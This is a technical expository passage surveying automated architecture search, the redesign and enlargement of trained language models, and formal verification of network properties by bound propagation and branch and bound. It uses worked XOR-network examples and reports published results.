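*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, NeurIPS 2025) describes a similar system called Genesys. It represents each design as a tree of parts, and its agents normally rewrite one part at a time instead of the whole program. This raised the share of attempts that produced a working design by about 86 percentage points over direct prompting. Genesys trains many models at 14 million parameters and fewer at each larger size, up to 350 million. Of 1,162 designs, 1,062 went through pretraining, and the best beat GPT-2 and Mamba2 on six of nine benchmarks. The models were even smaller than ASI-Arch's finalists.

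*Composer* (Acun, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, has been tested on much larger networks, but it does not use a language model to search. It varies only the order of attention layers and feed-forward layers (which apply the same small network at every position of the text). A standard transformer alternates the two. A 32-layer network has 2^32 possible orders, over four billion, so the team searched stacks of six or 16 layers and then enlarged the best patterns by repeating or stretching them. They used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next design to train.

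A six-layer stack has only 64 possible orders, but the enlarged designs, with two feed-forward layers for each attention layer, outperformed Llama 3.2, a standard transformer from Meta, at sizes from 350 million to 8 billion parameters. They lowered the validation loss by 0.03, raised accuracy by 2% to 2.1% on average, and trained 1.25 times as fast.

Acun and colleagues found that the results of a small search depend heavily on its test data. When they scaled the model down to 4 million parameters and its web text to 98.6 million tokens, the winning design barely beat Llama 3.2 at one billion parameters, and its lead narrowed with longer training. Searches that used synthetic tests of skills such as copying and recall produced better designs. ASI-Arch screened its candidates at 20 million parameters on web text, so it may have promoted some poor designs and dropped some good ones.

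*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) combines a language model with the older search methods. The language model writes one complete network, then divides it into a scaffold with named slots that each accept several interchangeable modules. A conventional search algorithm then chooses the module for each slot. The combination was tested on 17 tasks, most of them outside language, and on 11 it beat published baselines, including designs by experts in the task. Language models found good designs quickly but then stopped finding better ones, and switching to conventional search at that point brought further gains. All five language models tested could write a good starting network, but building a usable search space required a more capable model.

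### Proposals that resemble one another

One likely reason for the early plateau is that language models keep returning to familiar designs, which *LLM-NAS* (Zhu, Zhang and Huang, 2025) calls exploration bias. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 for image networks from HW-NAS-Bench, which covers Dong and Yang's 15,625 designs. With a plain request, the proposals clustered in a small part of the space and missed much of the range of speeds. Asking for varied speeds and feeding back earlier results helped, but gaps remained.

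Their remedy was to split the space into six groups by the number and size of the convolutions on a cell's six connections. The groups differ greatly in size. Counting the combinations gives 6,144 designs with exactly one large convolution and only 265 with four or more. Requiring proposals from every group produced nearly complete coverage. But this works only if people know in advance how to divide the space, which is much harder when a design may be any program.

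Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the origin of each design idea in ASI-Arch. It attributed 51.7% to the library of human papers, 38.2% to the system's own experiments and 10.1% to neither. Among the 105 selected designs, the share attributed to neither was 6.6%. The best designs mostly recombined gates and convolutions that researchers already used. This is a sensible way to get small improvements, but it gives little reason to expect a change as large as the transformer.

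A recent experiment attacked the problem by giving the agents different backgrounds. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, set up 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and gave each a profile from a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or streaming algorithms. To choose whose turn it was, the program computed for each agent

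average reward + c·√(log N / n)

where n is the number of turns the agent has had, N is the total for the team and c sets the weight of the second term. Older turns count for less in all three quantities. An agent that has rarely had a turn therefore gets a bonus, which shrinks as its turns accumulate. Without the profiles, the search plateaued early.

The team found its best design within 80 turns, whereas ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments. The design adds a second, simpler memory to Gated DeltaNet-2, a newer relative of DeltaNet, and beats Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category of test at 1.3 billion parameters. The comparison was also fairer, because Liu, An and colleagues gave every design the same amount of computation, so slower designs were trained on fewer tokens. They also rejected any design whose training steps took 1.2 times as long as the baseline's.

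Even so, the agents could change only the recurrent layer, not the depth, width or feed-forward layers. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which extends the approach to training data and training algorithms, also used linear attention as its architecture task, so much of the evidence comes from one family of designs. Xu and colleagues applied the lessons of their 105 designs to other families at 340 million parameters. Mamba2 gained 0.35 points and HGRN2 gained 0.14. GLA gained 2.05, but it had started well behind, and its improved version still scored slightly below the unmodified HGRN2.

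None of these papers reports that a leading laboratory's frontier model uses a design invented by a language model. This is only weak evidence that no such model exists, because laboratories often keep the designs of their strongest models secret. But the published results are still far from frontier scale, since A.X K2 has more than 500 times as many parameters as ASI-Arch's finalists.

Automated search of the older kind has been used to produce released language models. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes how Nvidia cut an already trained model from 120 billion parameters to 74 billion so that, with its weights compressed, it would fit in 24 gigabytes of memory. A trained component called a router chose which parts to keep. Nvidia trained the router with two losses, one measuring how far the smaller model's outputs differed from the original's and the other how far its size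 was from the target. Only the first loss was used to train the model's weights.

### Replacing a network block by block

Nvidia had earlier developed a different method for redesigning trained models. *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) started from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta transformer with 80 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part could take six forms: the original, three versions that store less data per token, a single table of weights, or nothing. The feed-forward part had nine versions, from full width down to nothing. Each layer therefore had 54 options, which gives 54^80, or about 10^138, possible networks.

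Puzzle avoids training whole candidates by training the replacement parts separately. The original network, or parent, processes a text, and the program records what goes into each block and what comes out. A replacement block receives the same input, and training adjusts its weights to reduce

(squared difference from the parent's output) / (squared size of the parent's output)

This ratio is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a block that outputs only zeros. Because each replacement depends only on the parent, many chips can train different blocks at the same time. Bercovich and colleagues also trained attention and feed-forward versions separately, which requires at most (6 + 9) × 80 = 1,200 small training jobs instead of 54 × 80 = 4,320. About one billion tokens were enough for this training.

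A close copy of a block can still ruin the network, as the nine-parameter XOR network shows. Take its hidden layer as the block and replace the two ReLU units with a purely linear layer. On the four rows of the XOR table, the best linear copy is

h1 = x1 + x2

h2 = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.25

The first value is exact, and the second is off by 0.25 on each row. The ratio is 0.25/7, or less than 4%. But the output h1 − 2·h2 is now 0.5 for every input, so the network no longer computes XOR. Further training cannot fix this, because the new design cannot compute XOR without a non-linear function.

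Puzzle therefore needs two more stages. In the first, it scores each replacement and uses an optimization program to pick one version per layer, seeking the best total score within limits on memory and speed. This treats the effects of separate replacements as if they added up. In the second, it assembles the chosen parts and trains the whole network to imitate the parent, which allows later blocks to adapt to the errors of earlier ones.

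The training stages together used at most 45 billion tokens, 0.3% of the 15 trillion Meta used to train the parent. The two resulting models, with 51 and 49 billion parameters, run on a single Nvidia H100 chip, generate text 2.17 times as fast as the parent, and keep 98.4% of its benchmark accuracy. The method requires the parent's weights but not its training data, so an outside company can apply it to any openly available model.

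The 0.3% figure is based on tokens and somewhat understates the computation, since the parent also has to process the texts that the new network learns from. Because 98.4% is an average, the loss on a particular ability can be larger. Bercovich and colleagues had to train the 49-billion-parameter model further to preserve its ability to handle texts of 128,000 tokens.

### Replacing the attention layers

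Nvidia made Jet-Nemotron, a family of small models introduced in 2025, mainly by changing the attention in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The developers froze the feed-forward weights, which hold most of a layer's parameters, and trained a supernet in which each layer could use either ordinary or linear attention. They searched the supernet for the few layers where ordinary attention mattered most, and used linear attention in the rest. They also compared existing forms of linear attention, designed a new one with a convolution that adapts to the text, and tuned its dimensions for speed on the chip.

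After the search, the developers unfroze the whole network and continued training. The two training stages used about 400 billion tokens, roughly 2% of the 18 trillion that Alibaba reports for Qwen2.5. The 2-billion-parameter version matched or beat Qwen3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models of similar size on a broad set of benchmarks. On very long texts it generated tokens up to 53.6 times as fast, because a fixed-size memory does not grow with each token.

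The faster models can be worse at looking up items in a long text, which depends on the layers that keep ordinary attention. *DASH* (2026) chooses those layers by gradient descent, as DARTS chose operations, and reduces the search to minutes on a single GPU. Its hybrids, built from a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, retrieved information from long texts better than the released Jet-Nemotron models and remained competitive on general benchmarks. This kind of redesign could therefore still improve on what Jet-Nemotron's search had found.

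### From tokens to bytes

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens before the network processes it, might seem the hardest design choice to change, because the first and last tables of weights have one row for each token. It also removes direct information about spelling. LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of "LMU München", which the model behind ChatGPT receives as "LM", "U" and "München", so the input doesn't directly show that the last token contains two n's.

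Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Retrofitting language models to operate over bytes*, a paper in *Nature*, converted trained models to read bytes instead. A byte is the basic unit in which computers store text. It has 256 possible values and usually stands for one letter, although "ü" takes two. Feeding bytes straight into a transformer would make its input at least four times as long on average. In their preprint, *Bolmo* (2025), the researchers avoid this by adding small parts around the original network:

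1. A table turns each byte into a list of numbers. The model also looks up the longest old token that ends at that byte, so the original token table stays in use.
2. One recurrent layer reads the bytes in order.
3. A boundary predictor groups the bytes into patches, which are often about as long as a token.
4. The original transformer processes one list of numbers per patch.
5. Four more recurrent layers combine its results with the individual bytes and predict the next byte.

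The boundary predictor looks one byte ahead when it processes a prompt, because where a tokenizer ends a token depends on the text that follows. A tokenizer may end a token after "Wor" if an exclamation mark comes next, but not if "ld" does. Earlier byte models could not look ahead, so they could not reproduce the original tokenizer's boundaries exactly.

The new parts first learn to reproduce the original model's behavior, and then the whole network trains on bytes. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that the two stages used about 49 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model, or about 0.8% of the number used to pretrain its source, Olmo 3. The converted model has 330 million more parameters than the original, an increase of 4.5%.

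The score on tasks that involve individual characters rose from 54.3 to 78.1, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI聊天機器人學會「逐位元」閱讀 精細理解文字能力大躍進* (何, 2026). Some of that gain may come from practice, since the training data included exercises in the style of a standard character test. The converted models were slightly less likely to write working code on the first attempt, although Bolmo did better on average across a set of coding tasks. Graphcore Research's *Bolmo* also reports some overall loss of performance compared with Olmo 3.

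The *Nature* paper covers models of up to about 8 billion parameters, converted from Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3. *One Byte, One Token* applies the idea to a model with 27 billion parameters, without using patches. The method keeps only the 256 single-byte rows of the original token table, so the network needs hardly any new parts and the conversion relies entirely on continued training. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) describes a more gradual method, in which the new model first reads bytes while still predicting tokens, then learns to write bytes as well.

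### How much is still fixed

| Redesign | Parent | Extra training, as a share of the parent's pretraining tokens | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | Llama 3.1 70B | up to 0.3% | 2.17 times the speed | 1.6% of benchmark accuracy |
| Jet-Nemotron | Qwen2.5 | about 2% | up to 53.6 times the speed on long texts | weaker long-text retrieval than later hybrids |
| Bolmo | Olmo 3 7B | about 0.8% | 24 points on character tasks | a little overall accuracy |

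Engineers can therefore change parts of a design that once seemed permanent, with one or two percent as much training as the original run. "Fixed at training time" still describes a single training run and the network that a company finally releases well, but not the whole life of a model, because a developer, or anyone who has downloaded the weights, can change the design between a training run and a release.

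All three methods are limited in how much they can change. They can keep most of what the parent network learned because they leave much of its structure in place. Puzzle requires every new block to accept and return lists of the same length as the old one. Jet-Nemotron retains the feed-forward layers, and Bolmo keeps the whole transformer in the middle. A change that left no part of the old network usable would amount to training a new one from scratch. None of the methods makes the network much larger, and Puzzle makes it smaller.

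Whether existing safety evidence still applies depends on which part of the network changed. The proof that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 in a single pass also covers Puzzle's networks, because each replacement is a shallow operation and the number of layers does not rise. The proof does not automatically cover Jet-Nemotron or Bolmo, because they contain recurrent layers that someone would have to check separately. An assessor who repeats the behavioral tests on the new weights can ask Bolmo the same written questions as Olmo 3, but a certificate covering small changes to Olmo 3's token inputs would not describe the inputs that Bolmo receives.

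## Enlarging a trained network

Puzzle, Jet-Nemotron and Bolmo redesigned trained networks without making them much larger. Researchers have also tried for decades to grow networks. In *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, Fahlman and Lebiere (1990) began with a minimal network and added hidden units one at a time, freezing each new unit's incoming weights once it was in place. NEAT, an evolutionary method that Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, started from small networks and used random mutations to change weights and to add units and connections. In *Net2Net*, Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) introduced function-preserving growth, in which the larger network initially gives the same output as the smaller one on every input. Before that, growing a network could make it worse, and some of the later training went into recovering the lost performance.

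The most elaborate use of growth in a single project was in training OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the five-player team video game Dota 2 in 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe more than twenty "surgeries" over ten months of training, each of which adapted the trained network to a new version of the game, new inputs or a change of architecture. They switched to a new version of the game only eight days before the championship match, which they could not have done if every change had required training from scratch.

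Berner and colleagues then trained the final design from scratch. This took two months and about 20% of the original computation, and the new network won more than 98% of its games against the old one. So the repeatedly altered network had settled at a lower level of play than its design allowed. The comparison slightly understates the value of surgery, because the second run started with a design and settings that the first had taken ten months to find. They estimate that restarting after each of the twenty major changes would have taken 40 months.

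### Adding units

To widen the small XOR network, copy h2 to a new unit h3, with the same incoming weights and bias, and give each copy half of the old output weight:

h2 = h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − h2 − h3

The output weight of −2 has become two weights of −1, so y is unchanged for every input, including those outside the XOR table. The network has grown from nine parameters to thirteen, a factor of about 1.4. Chen and colleagues illustrate their method on a network of the same shape. When a larger expansion creates several copies of one unit, each copy gets an equal share of the original output weight.

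Exact copies of a hidden unit stay identical during further training. Suppose the target for the input (1, 1) changes from 0 to 0.5. The output is still 0, so the error is −0.5. For each copy's output weight, the slope of the squared error is 2 × (−0.5) × 1 = −1, and at a learning rate of 0.1 both weights move from −1 to −0.9. For each incoming weight, the slope is 2 × (−0.5) × (−1) × 1 = 1, so all four move from 1 to 0.9. The two biases also change by the same amount, so the copies are still identical, and the same calculation applies to every later step. The network therefore can compute only what a network with two hidden units can, even though it has thirteen parameters.

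Copying also changes how fast the network learns. The pair's combined output weight has moved from −2 to −1.8, whereas a single unit's would have moved only to −1.9.

Chen and colleagues separate the copies by adding a little random noise to all but the first. If the bias of h3 becomes −0.99, the output at (1, 1) is −0.01 instead of 0, so the enlarged network no longer computes exactly the same function as the original. Noise is unnecessary if training already uses dropout, which switches off random units at each step, so the copies receive different updates. Another solution is to divide the output weight unevenly, into −0.5 and −1.5. The sum is still exactly −2, but the slopes for the incoming weights are now 0.5 and 1.5, so the copies differ after one step.

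An engineer can instead add a new unit with random incoming weights, so that it doesn't duplicate an existing one. But such units often end up inactive. In *Shared-Weights Extender and Gradient Voting for Neural Network Expansion* (2025), Chatzis, Kordonis and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on images of handwritten digits, doubled the number of hidden units and continued training for five more passes through the data. By then, between 82% and 93% of the randomly initialized new units output zero for every image and could no longer learn. On pictures of clothing, the share was 43% to 52%.

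Their remedy transfers a small, learned part of each existing unit's incoming weights and bias to the new unit, in one brief adjustment before normal training resumes. None of the new units in this test became inactive afterwards. On CIFAR-100, networks grown this way reached 59.6% accuracy, against 53.9% for networks that started at the final size. On the clothing pictures, the fixed-size networks were still about one point better. Growth can therefore supply fresh units to a network that has lost plasticity, but only if the new units stay active.

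### Adding layers

Chen and colleagues deepen a network by inserting a layer that at first copies its input. In the XOR network, such a layer would compute ReLU(h1) and ReLU(h2), which equal h1 and h2 because neither is ever negative. The new layer adds four weights and two biases, bringing the total to fifteen parameters, and needs no noise because its two units receive different values. The method depends on the non-linear function and fails with the logistic sigmoid, which maps every number into the range from 0 to 1.

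In networks such as transformers, where a layer adds its result to its input, there is a more general method. The engineer inserts a block of the form

x + α·B(x)

where x is the list of numbers passing through the network, B is the new block's calculation and α is a trainable number called a gate. With α = 0 the block passes x through unchanged, whatever weights B contains.

A small block in the XOR network shows how the gate learns. Let it sit between the hidden layer and the output and change only h1:

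y = h1 + α·c·ReLU(h1 − h2) − 2·h2

Here c is the block's own output weight. Suppose again that the target for (1, 1) has changed to 0.5. For that input h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, so the ReLU gives 1. As long as the output is still 0, the slope of the loss is −c with respect to α and −α with respect to c.

| Starting values | Slope for α | Slope for c | After one step at a learning rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
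| α = 0, c = 1 | −1 | 0 | α = 0.1, c = 1 |
| α = 1, c = 0 | 0 | −1 | α = 1, c = 0.1 |
| α = 0, c = 0 | 0 | 0 | no change |

All three starting points preserve the function. In the first, the gate opens at step one of training, and the weights behind it begin to learn at step two. In the second, the output weight changes first. In the third, two values start at zero and each makes the other's gradient zero, so neither changes and the block never learns.

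*Exact Network Surgery* (Khemais, 2026) proves this for blocks of any size. An engineer might set both the gate and the weights to zero for extra safety, but in Khemais's experiment the slopes of such a block stayed at exactly zero for all 600 training steps. A block with a closed gate and random weights started learning as predicted. Inserting the block did not change a single bit in any of the 1,600 tested outputs. This exactness requires every number inside the new block to be finite, because 0 times an infinite value is undefined in computer arithmetic.

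Widening has the same problem. If all the weights into and out of a new unit are zero, the unit outputs zero and receives no gradient. When Mallik and colleagues grew a language model from 32 million to 286 million parameters by padding its weights with zeros, the final loss was 2.76 without added noise and 2.46 with it.

### Normalization, attention heads and experts

Some operations in a transformer depend on how many numbers they receive, which makes exact growth harder. Normalization, for example, typically divides each number in a list by the list's root mean square (the square root of the average of the squares). For the list (3, 4) this is 3.54, and the result is (0.85, 1.13). If an engineer widens the list to (3, 4, 0, 0), the root mean square falls to 2.5 and the first two results rise to 1.2 and 1.6. These are 41% too large, so the engineer has to scale them back down. Copying the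 list to get (3, 4, 3, 4) avoids this because it leaves the root mean square unchanged. Batch normalization, used in many image networks, relies on averages over a batch of examples, so Chen and colleagues have to run training data through the network to measure those averages before they insert a copying layer.

Widening an attention head by copying its entries also changes how it distributes attention. A head scores each earlier position by multiplying two lists, a query and a key, entry by entry and adding the products, then usually dividing the sum by the square root of the lists' length. Copying every entry doubles the sum but increases the divisor by only 41%, so the scores rise by 41%. Two positions with scores of 1 and 0 would then receive 80% and 20% of the attention instead of 73% and 27%. Mallik and colleagues therefore copy complete heads in their version of Net2Net. Each copied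 head works exactly as before, and only the weights applied to its output are reduced to account for the duplicates.

Mixture-of-experts models can also grow by gaining experts. In A.X K2, a router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token. If engineers duplicated all the experts and their router weights but still picked 8, each copy would tie with its original, and the 8 places would go to four experts and their duplicates. Wang, Ding and colleagues therefore double both the number of experts and the number picked in *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2026). They also add noise to the copies, with a spread about 1% as large as that of the original weights. This raised accuracy on later tests by about 1% compared with exact copies. More noise could do harm, and new experts with random weights did much worse.

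To add depth, Wang and colleagues copy whole layers, which alters the network's function at first. The layers can be copied in place (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3) or as a stack (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3). In a well-trained model, the weights tend to get larger from the early layers to the late ones. Stacking breaks this pattern where the copy of the first layer follows the last layer. In one model, the drop in weight size there was about ten times the usual difference between neighboring layers. Copying in place worked better once the small model had been trained on more than about 20 tokens per active parameter (a parameter used to process any one token). With less training, the two methods worked about equally well.

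### Does growth save computation?

Exact preservation turns out to matter less than one might expect. Mallik and colleagues propose a simple rule called shrink-zero-perturb that gives it up on purpose:

1. Multiply all the old weights by 0.4.
2. Place them in larger tables and fill the remaining entries with zeros.
3. Add random noise to every entry, with a standard deviation of 1/√width.

In the XOR network, the first step alone multiplies every output by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the four rows of the table give 0, 0.16, 0.16 and 0. The outputs keep their pattern, but the old units no longer dominate the new ones. The noise then gives the new units a signal to learn from.

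They tested the rule on language models with 14 million to 1.2 billion parameters, all with eight layers and differing only in width. It consistently did better than Net2Net. It also beat HyperCloning, a newer copying method, when a model grew from 77 million to 287 million parameters. Its loss was 3.14 early in training, against 4.18 for HyperCloning, and 1.67 against 1.69 by the end. At 1.2 billion parameters, the grown model scored higher than one trained from scratch on all six question-answering and common-sense tests, with one run of each.

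A network can usefully grow only by a limited factor. For each amount of computation, Mallik and colleagues fitted a curve to the final losses at different growth factors and used it to find the factor beyond which growing a network is no better than training from scratch. The table shows this limit for a target of 287 million parameters and a full budget of 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Share of the full budget used | Largest useful growth factor, if the small model is free | If its training counts as a cost |
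|---|---|---|
| 17% | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| 52% | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| 76% | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 4.6 | 1.0 (no gain) |

The middle column applies to someone who has downloaded a small model, and the right-hand column to a laboratory that has to train it first. For the laboratory, growth helps if training has to stop early but brings no gain over the full run. The figures are rough, since resampling the data gave an uncertainty of about 2 for the final bound of 4.6, but the bound for a smaller target was about 4.5 and much more certain. With Net2Net, the bound fell to 1 by the end even when the small model's training was not counted. Doubling the number of parameters was the most reliable choice throughout, and Mallik and colleagues recommend it to anyone who can do only one run.

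The benefit also shrinks as training data increases. The paper's fitted formulas for doubling a network to 287 million parameters predict a loss 0.040 lower than training from scratch at 10 tokens per parameter, 0.033 lower at 20 and 0.021 lower at 100. The last figure is an extrapolation, since the longest runs used 30 tokens per parameter. Mallik and colleagues advise using growth at 20 tokens per parameter or fewer. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 840 tokens per parameter, which may help explain why growth is rare in production.

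Wenyu Du and colleagues were more optimistic in an earlier paper, *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024), which recommends stacking copies of a small model's layers as an efficient way to pretrain a larger one. Two differences explain much of the disagreement. First, stacking adds depth, whereas Mallik and colleagues studied only width, and they note that Du and colleagues also found function-preserving growth in width alone to be weak. Second, Du and colleagues grew their models after a short initial training period, so training the small model took little compute. Mallik and colleagues point out that the curves in the 2024 paper also contain an upper bound on the growth factor, which the paper doesn't report.

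The gain reported in the largest recent success depends heavily on which computation is counted. Wang and colleagues trained a 17-billion-parameter model on about 600 billion tokens. They then doubled its layers from 28 to 56 and trained it on another 300 billion tokens, and finally doubled its experts from 96 to 192 and trained it on 100 billion more. The resulting model had 70 billion parameters and averaged 64.2% accuracy on a set of benchmarks, 10.6% (about 6 points) better than a model trained from scratch with the same amount of additional computation. This comparison excludes the computation used to train the original 17-billion-parameter model.

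In a smaller experiment that grew a model from 3 to 6 billion parameters, growth was only about as good as training from scratch, or slightly better, once all the computation was counted. It did worse than training from scratch when it came so late that little of the computing budget was left. Growth is therefore a good way to use a model that already exists, but a laboratory has much less reason to train a small model just to enlarge it.

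Choosing a growth method by a quick trial is risky. Unlu (2026), in *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*, tried several ways of doubling the width of a language model with 8.5 million parameters. One method copied every unit, and another placed the old network in one half of the new width and left the other half inactive at the start. Both preserved the network's function, so a test at the moment of growth could not distinguish them.

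After 16 training steps, copying was ahead in all six comparisons. After 128 steps, it was still ahead in the three that used shuffled data and dropout but had fallen behind in the three that used neither. Most differences were tiny, and 128 steps amount to only about 1.6 million tokens, so the study is stronger evidence against relying on short trials than for either method. Of the signals Unlu compared that take little compute, the most reliable was how little the enlarged model's predictions diverged from the original's after training resumed. It correctly predicted the winner in 10 of 12 settings.

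### What a grown network forgets

A network can gain capacity from growth and still lose what it had learned. To measure the gain, Lok counts the independent ways small changes to the parameters can alter the network's outputs, a number called its functional rank (at most seven for the nine-parameter XOR network). The block added to the XOR network above does not increase this rank. Because h1 is never smaller than h2, ReLU(h1 − h2) equals h1 − h2, and opening the gate has the same effect as adjusting the two old output weights. A bias of −0.5 inside the block's ReLU would put a new crease at x1 + x2 = 0.5, and the gate would then raise the rank by one.

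Lok enlarged a transformer from 12 layers to 48, and from 253 million parameters to 857 million, by adding 36 blocks with closed gates. At first the 604 million new parameters supplied exactly 36 new directions, one per gate, because the weights behind a closed gate have no effect. When Lok disabled a quarter of the added blocks, the number fell to 27, so the number of new directions depends on how many added blocks are working, not on how many parameters they contain.

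The original model had learned from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Lok trained the enlarged model on books and, in some runs, then on program code. Lok measured forgetting by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

| Training after growth | Weights that could change | Tested on | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
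| Books | new blocks only | WikiText | 25.9 | 92 to 93 |
| Books, then code | new blocks only | books | 28 | 437 to 481 |
| New text mixed with old text | all | WikiText | 25.9 | about 127 |

All 36 directions were still present in every case. The model forgot the books most (second row), which it had learned after growing and lost when it learned code. Training on code changed how the model used the new blocks. The directions in which they could change the output were almost at right angles to those after training on the books, with a median angle of about 86 degrees.

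All 36 directions survived, but 36 is the highest score the measure can give, and Lok acknowledges that the last blocks of a trained 48-layer network would reach it easily. The stronger result is that the new directions also stayed independent of a large sample of the old ones. The experiment also shows that added capacity does not protect what a network has learned. Because it includes no model of the original size trained on the same sequence of texts, it cannot establish that growth causes forgetting.

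Mixing in old text is the usual protection against forgetting, and Lok cites earlier work in which it was enough for a model of fixed size. It was not enough in the third row, though Lok chose that recipe because it was known to destroy the old function. These tests measured only how well a model predicts text. But a model's refusals and other safety behavior are also stored in its weights, so anyone who grows a model and continues training it should expect to repeat the safety tests, even if the growth itself changed no output.

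### Freezing the old part

Freezing the old weights and training only the new ones can fail to preserve a network's earlier performance. In the first row of Lok's table, perplexity on WikiText rose from 25.9 to more than 92, even though none of the original weights had changed. This happened because the new blocks sat between the old layers and the output and altered everything that passed through them.

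The XOR network behaves in the same way. Freeze its nine parameters, set c to 1 and let training move the gate to 0.5. The network then computes

y = h1 + 0.5·(h1 − h2) − 2·h2

and the four rows of the table give 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5. Every original number is intact, but three of the four answers are wrong. Cascade-correlation has a similar gap. Fahlman and Lebiere list as an advantage that the network keeps the structures it has built even if the training examples change. This holds for the frozen hidden units, but the final output also depends on weights that are still free to change.

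Freezing also makes the network worse at its task. Bochkov (2025), in *Growing Transformers*, built a nine-layer language model three layers at a time, training only the newest layers and the output table at each stage. Its final perplexity on the training text was 4.12, compared with 3.71 for the same design with all layers trained together. Training in stages cut the number of parameters trainable at any one time from 180.5 million to 105 million, which reduces the memory the optimizer needs for its running averages. Bochkov ran each version once, did not tune the settings separately, and did not measure forgetting in this comparison.

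In a longer run with 16 layers, Bochkov trained small corrections to all the layers between stages, using a technique called LoRA, because keeping the early layers frozen makes the model increasingly rigid. These corrections change what the old layers compute, so the more an engineer relies on them, the less of the original network stays fixed.

Freezing the old weights does make growth reversible. Closing the gates or removing the new blocks restores the original network exactly, however much training has changed the new parts. In Lok's first experiment, this would return the WikiText perplexity to 25.9. But the restored network has none of the new skills. An operator who needs both the original behaviour and the new skills has to keep both versions and decide which one to run for each input, and an assessor has to test that decision too.

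## Proving safety properties of a finished network

Search, redesign and growth all end with a frozen network, whose behavior someone must then judge. A certificate covers a whole region of inputs, rather than only the ones people tested. The small XOR network is simple enough to certify by hand.

### Bounds on the small network

The network outputs 1 for the input (1, 0). Suppose the sensors that supply its inputs are accurate to within 0.1. A reasonable safety property is then

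y > 0.5 whenever 0.9 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.1 and −0.1 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.1

The region contains infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot cover it. Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed anywhere in the region. Its simplest form, interval bounds, keeps only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
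| h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | 0 | 0.2 |
| y = h1 − 2·h2 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 1.2 − 0 = 1.2 |

The lower limit of 0.4 is below 0.5, so this calculation fails to prove the property. The property is still true, because the true range of y is 0.8 to 1.0. The limit of 0.4 combines the smallest h1 with the largest h2, but no input produces both. h1 takes its smallest value, 0.8, only when x1 + x2 is 0.8, and h2 is then 0. A failed proof of this kind leaves open whether the property holds and is not evidence of a fault.

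The problem arises because h2 is an unstable unit, meaning it is off for some inputs in the region and on for others. Treating the two cases separately removes the problem.

- If h2 is off, x1 + x2 is at most 1. Then h1 lies between 0.8 and 1, and so does y.
- If h2 is on, x1 + x2 is at least 1. Then h1 lies between 1 and 1.2, h2 between 0 and 0.2, and y between 0.6 and 1.2.

Every input in the region falls under one of these cases, and y stays above 0.5 in both, which completes the proof.

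Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Across the region, h2 never rises above the straight line 0.5·(x1 + x2) − 0.4, which joins its values at the two ends. Putting that line in place of h2 gives

y ≥ (x1 + x2) − 2·(0.5·(x1 + x2) − 0.4) = 0.8

The terms in x1 + x2 cancel, and the limit is exact. The upper limit requires a line below h2, and any line a·(x1 + x2 − 1) with a between 0 and 1 works. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give y ≤ 1.2, while a slope of 0.5 gives the exact limit of 1.0. Leading verification programs use gradient methods to choose such slopes.

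Interval bounds alone can prove the property only for inputs within about 0.083 of (1, 0). One split extends that to 0.125. Linear bounds work up to 0.25, the distance at which the property becomes false.

### Branch and bound

In larger networks even good linear bounds leave gaps, so verification programs combine bounds with splitting in a procedure called branch and bound:

1. Look for a counterexample, usually by gradient descent on the input instead of the weights. If one turns up, the property is false.
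2. Compute bounds on the output. If they prove the property, stop.
3. Otherwise choose an unstable unit and make two subproblems, one with the unit on and one with it off.
4. Repeat for each subproblem, and discard those that the bounds prove or that no input can satisfy.

The procedure ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

A program can also split the input region instead of splitting on units. For the XOR network, halving the range of x1 gives one box with a lower limit of 0.6 and another with a lower limit of exactly 0.5, but the proof needs a limit above 0.5. Halving the second box along x2 completes the proof with three boxes. This method works well for networks with a few inputs but badly for images, which have thousands.

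The order of the splits matters a great deal because a good early choice can settle many later cases at once. Davis (2026) reports that lookahead, which tries several candidate splits and compares their effects before choosing one, consistently sped up two verifiers.

### Why the cost can explode

Each split can double the number of cases. Ten unstable units give up to 1,024 on/off combinations, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10^90. Good bounds eliminate most of these combinations early, but no known method guarantees this.

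There is a theoretical reason for this. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who introduced the verifier Reluplex, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to such a property is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that could always quickly find one or show that none exists would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. Most theorists believe no such method exists.

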